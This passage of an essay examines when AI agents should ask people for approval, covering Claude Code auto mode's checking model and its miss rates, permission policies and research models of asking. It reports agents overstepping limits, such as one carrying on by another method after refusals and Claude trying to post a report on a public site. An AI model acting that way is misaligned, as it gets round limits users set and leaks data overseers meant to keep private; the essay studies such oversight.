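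Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions taken by agents that its customers had built, and judged only 0.8 per cent irreversible. If that is typical, a perfect trigger for irreversibility would go off about 8 times in 1,000 actions, which most people could tolerate. (Those 8 wouldn't be the same as the 8 that matter. Sending a routine email to a customer is irreversible too.)

Claude itself made these judgements from the context of each action. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting customers' data by hand. Claude couldn't see how one action combined with others, and it couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one. All of the actions came from one company's models, and nearly half were in software engineering, where much of the work is easy to reverse.

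Because irreversible actions are rare, small classification errors can greatly distort the count. If Claude had wrongly classified just 0.5 per cent of the reversible actions as irreversible, about 5 of the 8 actions it labelled irreversible in every 1,000 would be mistakes. It may also have missed some irreversible actions, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Claude separately rated the risk of each action from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records and showing them to people who asked averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for putting bug fixes on live websites. So a model with some knowledge of people might also catch the moving of the clinic's staff notes, which the simpler triggers missed.

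### Letting a second model do the checking

Developers can reduce the number of questions by having another model review the agent's actions first. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a quick first check and for the whole process, in which a slower check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The last two columns below apply those rates to the invented month of 1,000 actions:

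| Check | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Caught, of 8 that matter | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 7.5 | 84 |
| Both checks | 17% | 0.4% | 6.6 | 4 |

The second check removes about 80 false alarms a month and misses roughly one more action that matters. The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

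In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It missed 116 of the 1,053, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Human review added very little to the automatic check, at least when people were approving one request after another. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Auto mode's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

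In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 cases, the checking model detected the danger, such as an imminent deletion, but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) might not have meant that the agent could overwrite the project's history. Such mistakes about what the user wanted are closer to errors of resolution than of detection. They are some evidence that detection is easier, although the cases are few and all involve kinds of damage that programmers already know about.

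Auto mode also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a flag usually leads to a refusal rather than a question to the user. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. Developers can use a broader trigger if each false alarm takes a few seconds of computing and none of anyone's attention.

But the new route may have problems of its own, and it can be worse than the original. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on by another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Anthropic describes a case where Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check stopped it.

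### Who writes the triggers

In current products, the developer, the user and the user's employer all help decide what an agent may do and when it must ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several arrangements. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot let users choose which actions to allow, which to block and which need their approval. In Cursor, another programming tool, administrators can set levels that range from allowing an action to forbidding it. The programming agent Devin asks people to approve its plan at the start and then the finished code.

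Proposals for written rules differ mainly in what they leave to the agent. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a standard way for agents to contact people. An agent asks if any of three conditions holds:

- its confidence in its next action is below a set level;
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions that need approval;
- it is going in circles or has used up its allowance of reasoning steps.

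The last condition is a kind of cost trigger, but it limits wasted effort rather than money. In the researchers' demonstration, an agent repairing a shop's checkout system asks which of two configuration files is in use because its confidence is below 0.8, then asks permission to restart the system because restarting is on the list. The demonstration is a single simulated case, so it gives no error rates.

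Combining triggers with "or" reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. If three unrelated triggers each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless actions, together they would flag about 14 per cent, or 141 of the clinic's 992. Moving the medical notes could still set off none of them.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that policy should determine which actions have a high impact, rather than the model guessing from the wording of a request. Its reasons are that a model can misjudge what is sensitive, that someone can manipulate it into treating a risky action as routine, and that where to draw the line is often a legal or business decision. In the paper's design, the people who deploy an agent attach requirements to each of its tools, and software outside the model checks those requirements before every use.

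The test covered seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. Some models became nearly useless when they had only written instructions to be cautious. GPT-4o's completion rate on properly authorised tasks fell from 79.2 per cent to 4.2 per cent when it was given the instructions. With the external checks, the models avoided 87.5 to 90.8 per cent of hazardous actions and completed 75 to 91.7 per cent of authorised tasks.

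That is a large improvement, but the test had 120 hazardous tasks and only 24 safe ones, while ordinary work has more safe tasks than hazardous ones. The safe tasks were also approved versions of the hazardous ones, so the results don't show how often the checks would interrupt routine actions.

The design still relies on judgement, because a separate model has to decide whether the user has approved the particular action. Anthropic's checking model made most of its mistakes on this decision. In guidance it has partly published, Anthropic instructs the model to look at an action's real effect, not just the text of the command, and to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. So "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than permission to act. The model also has more than twenty default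 rules, which users can edit, for blocking actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, and changing shared systems.

| Approach | Who decides what has a high impact | What a model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | whoever lists the irreversible actions | its own confidence |
| Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | whoever deploys the agent, tool by tool | whether the user has approved this action |
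| Claude Code's auto mode | Anthropic, with changes by users and administrators | what the action really does, and whether the user authorised it |

Fixed lists work best when the agent has few tools. A clinic could probably go through 20 tools in an afternoon. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that with hundreds of varied tools, the work becomes its own governance problem and needs people who know each field and have the authority to set policy.

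### Asking when the principal has little time

Even when all its questions are useful, an agent has to decide when to ask them. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study agents that share one busy person. Each agent lacks a piece of information it needs for its task. It can search for the answer itself, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also ask and keep searching, then withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

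Suppose the clinic's agent needs to know how many years of appointment letters to keep, and the manager may have mentioned this in an old email. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is somewhere in the records and *α* the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

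If *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. This falls to 21 per cent after one failure and about 4 per cent after four, because each failure makes it more likely that the email doesn't exist.

For an agent with no other work to do, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds. One is the number of failed searches after which it should ask. The other is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. With a question already pending and the person unavailable, another search is worthwhile only if

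$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

Here *η* is the penalty for having the person answer, *w* is the penalty for each period of delay, *a* is the chance that the person is available in a given period, and *c* is the penalty for a search. The bracket is what the agent saves by finding the answer itself. If *η* and *w* are 1 and *a* is 0.5, it saves 3. If *c* is 0.1, the agent should search after four failures, when a search is worth 0.13, but wait after five, when a search is worth only 0.07.

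The threshold for asking also depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. With the same numbers, the agent should ask immediately if the penalty is at most 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60. An agent that asks immediately keeps searching afterwards. With a penalty of 60, the agent searches longer than it would with a question pending, because finding the answer would still avoid the interruption.

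It can be right for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do. The agent can convert some files while the manager considers the question about the letters, whereas a search would delay the conversion. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent has one unit of other work. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily worse.

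Scoring each question separately doesn't always give the right order either. In another example, task A is urgent, but its agent will probably find the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent probably won't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, because A's agent may well find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free for the third. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method for handling these interactions cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three standard rules.

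The model begins after detection has succeeded. Each agent knows that something is missing, and the harm from delay and interruption is already specified. No task can finish until its agent has the answer, so the model excludes cases where an agent confidently makes a disastrous choice without realising that there was a question. In the model, the person also answers correctly however many questions came before. If needless questions make the clinic's manager less careful with the next one, an interruption does more harm than taking up the minute she needs to reply.

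### Knowledge that people put into the list

People who favour coarse triggers can answer most of these difficulties, because the agent doesn't need to know what people value if someone who does writes the list. The manager could tell the agent to ask before it lets anyone new read a file about a named member of staff. The agent could then catch the medical notes by comparing the file's old and new lists of readers.

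This is a good reply in the agent's case. The manager can write the rule broadly, accept some extra questions, and change the rule without retraining anything. But as with the smoke alarm, someone has to think of the harm first.

If her list covers the kinds of action behind 6 of the 8 that matter, an agent that follows every rule will still miss the other 2. Anthropic faced this problem when it listed the permissions that auto mode should suspend because they would let an agent run any code. It concluded that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

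A permission set in advance may also not fit a later context, according to an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The manager might sensibly allow the agent to email patients about appointments, and have no reason to reconsider that permission until the clinic opens a sexual health service. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions.

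The people who write the rules are often tired of answering approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any code in a particular programming language, which in practice allows nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. These users know what they value, but their rules mostly reflect a wish for fewer interruptions.

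Lists improve with experience. Anthropic keeps a log of times its agents went too far, and it has added rules about where confidential information may go. The checking model now checks whether a destination is public or private, because sending the same code may be routine for one destination and a leak for another. The clinic could likewise add a rule about staff records after the receptionist had read the notes. That would make the next person's diagnosis safer, but the receptionist would already know her colleague's.
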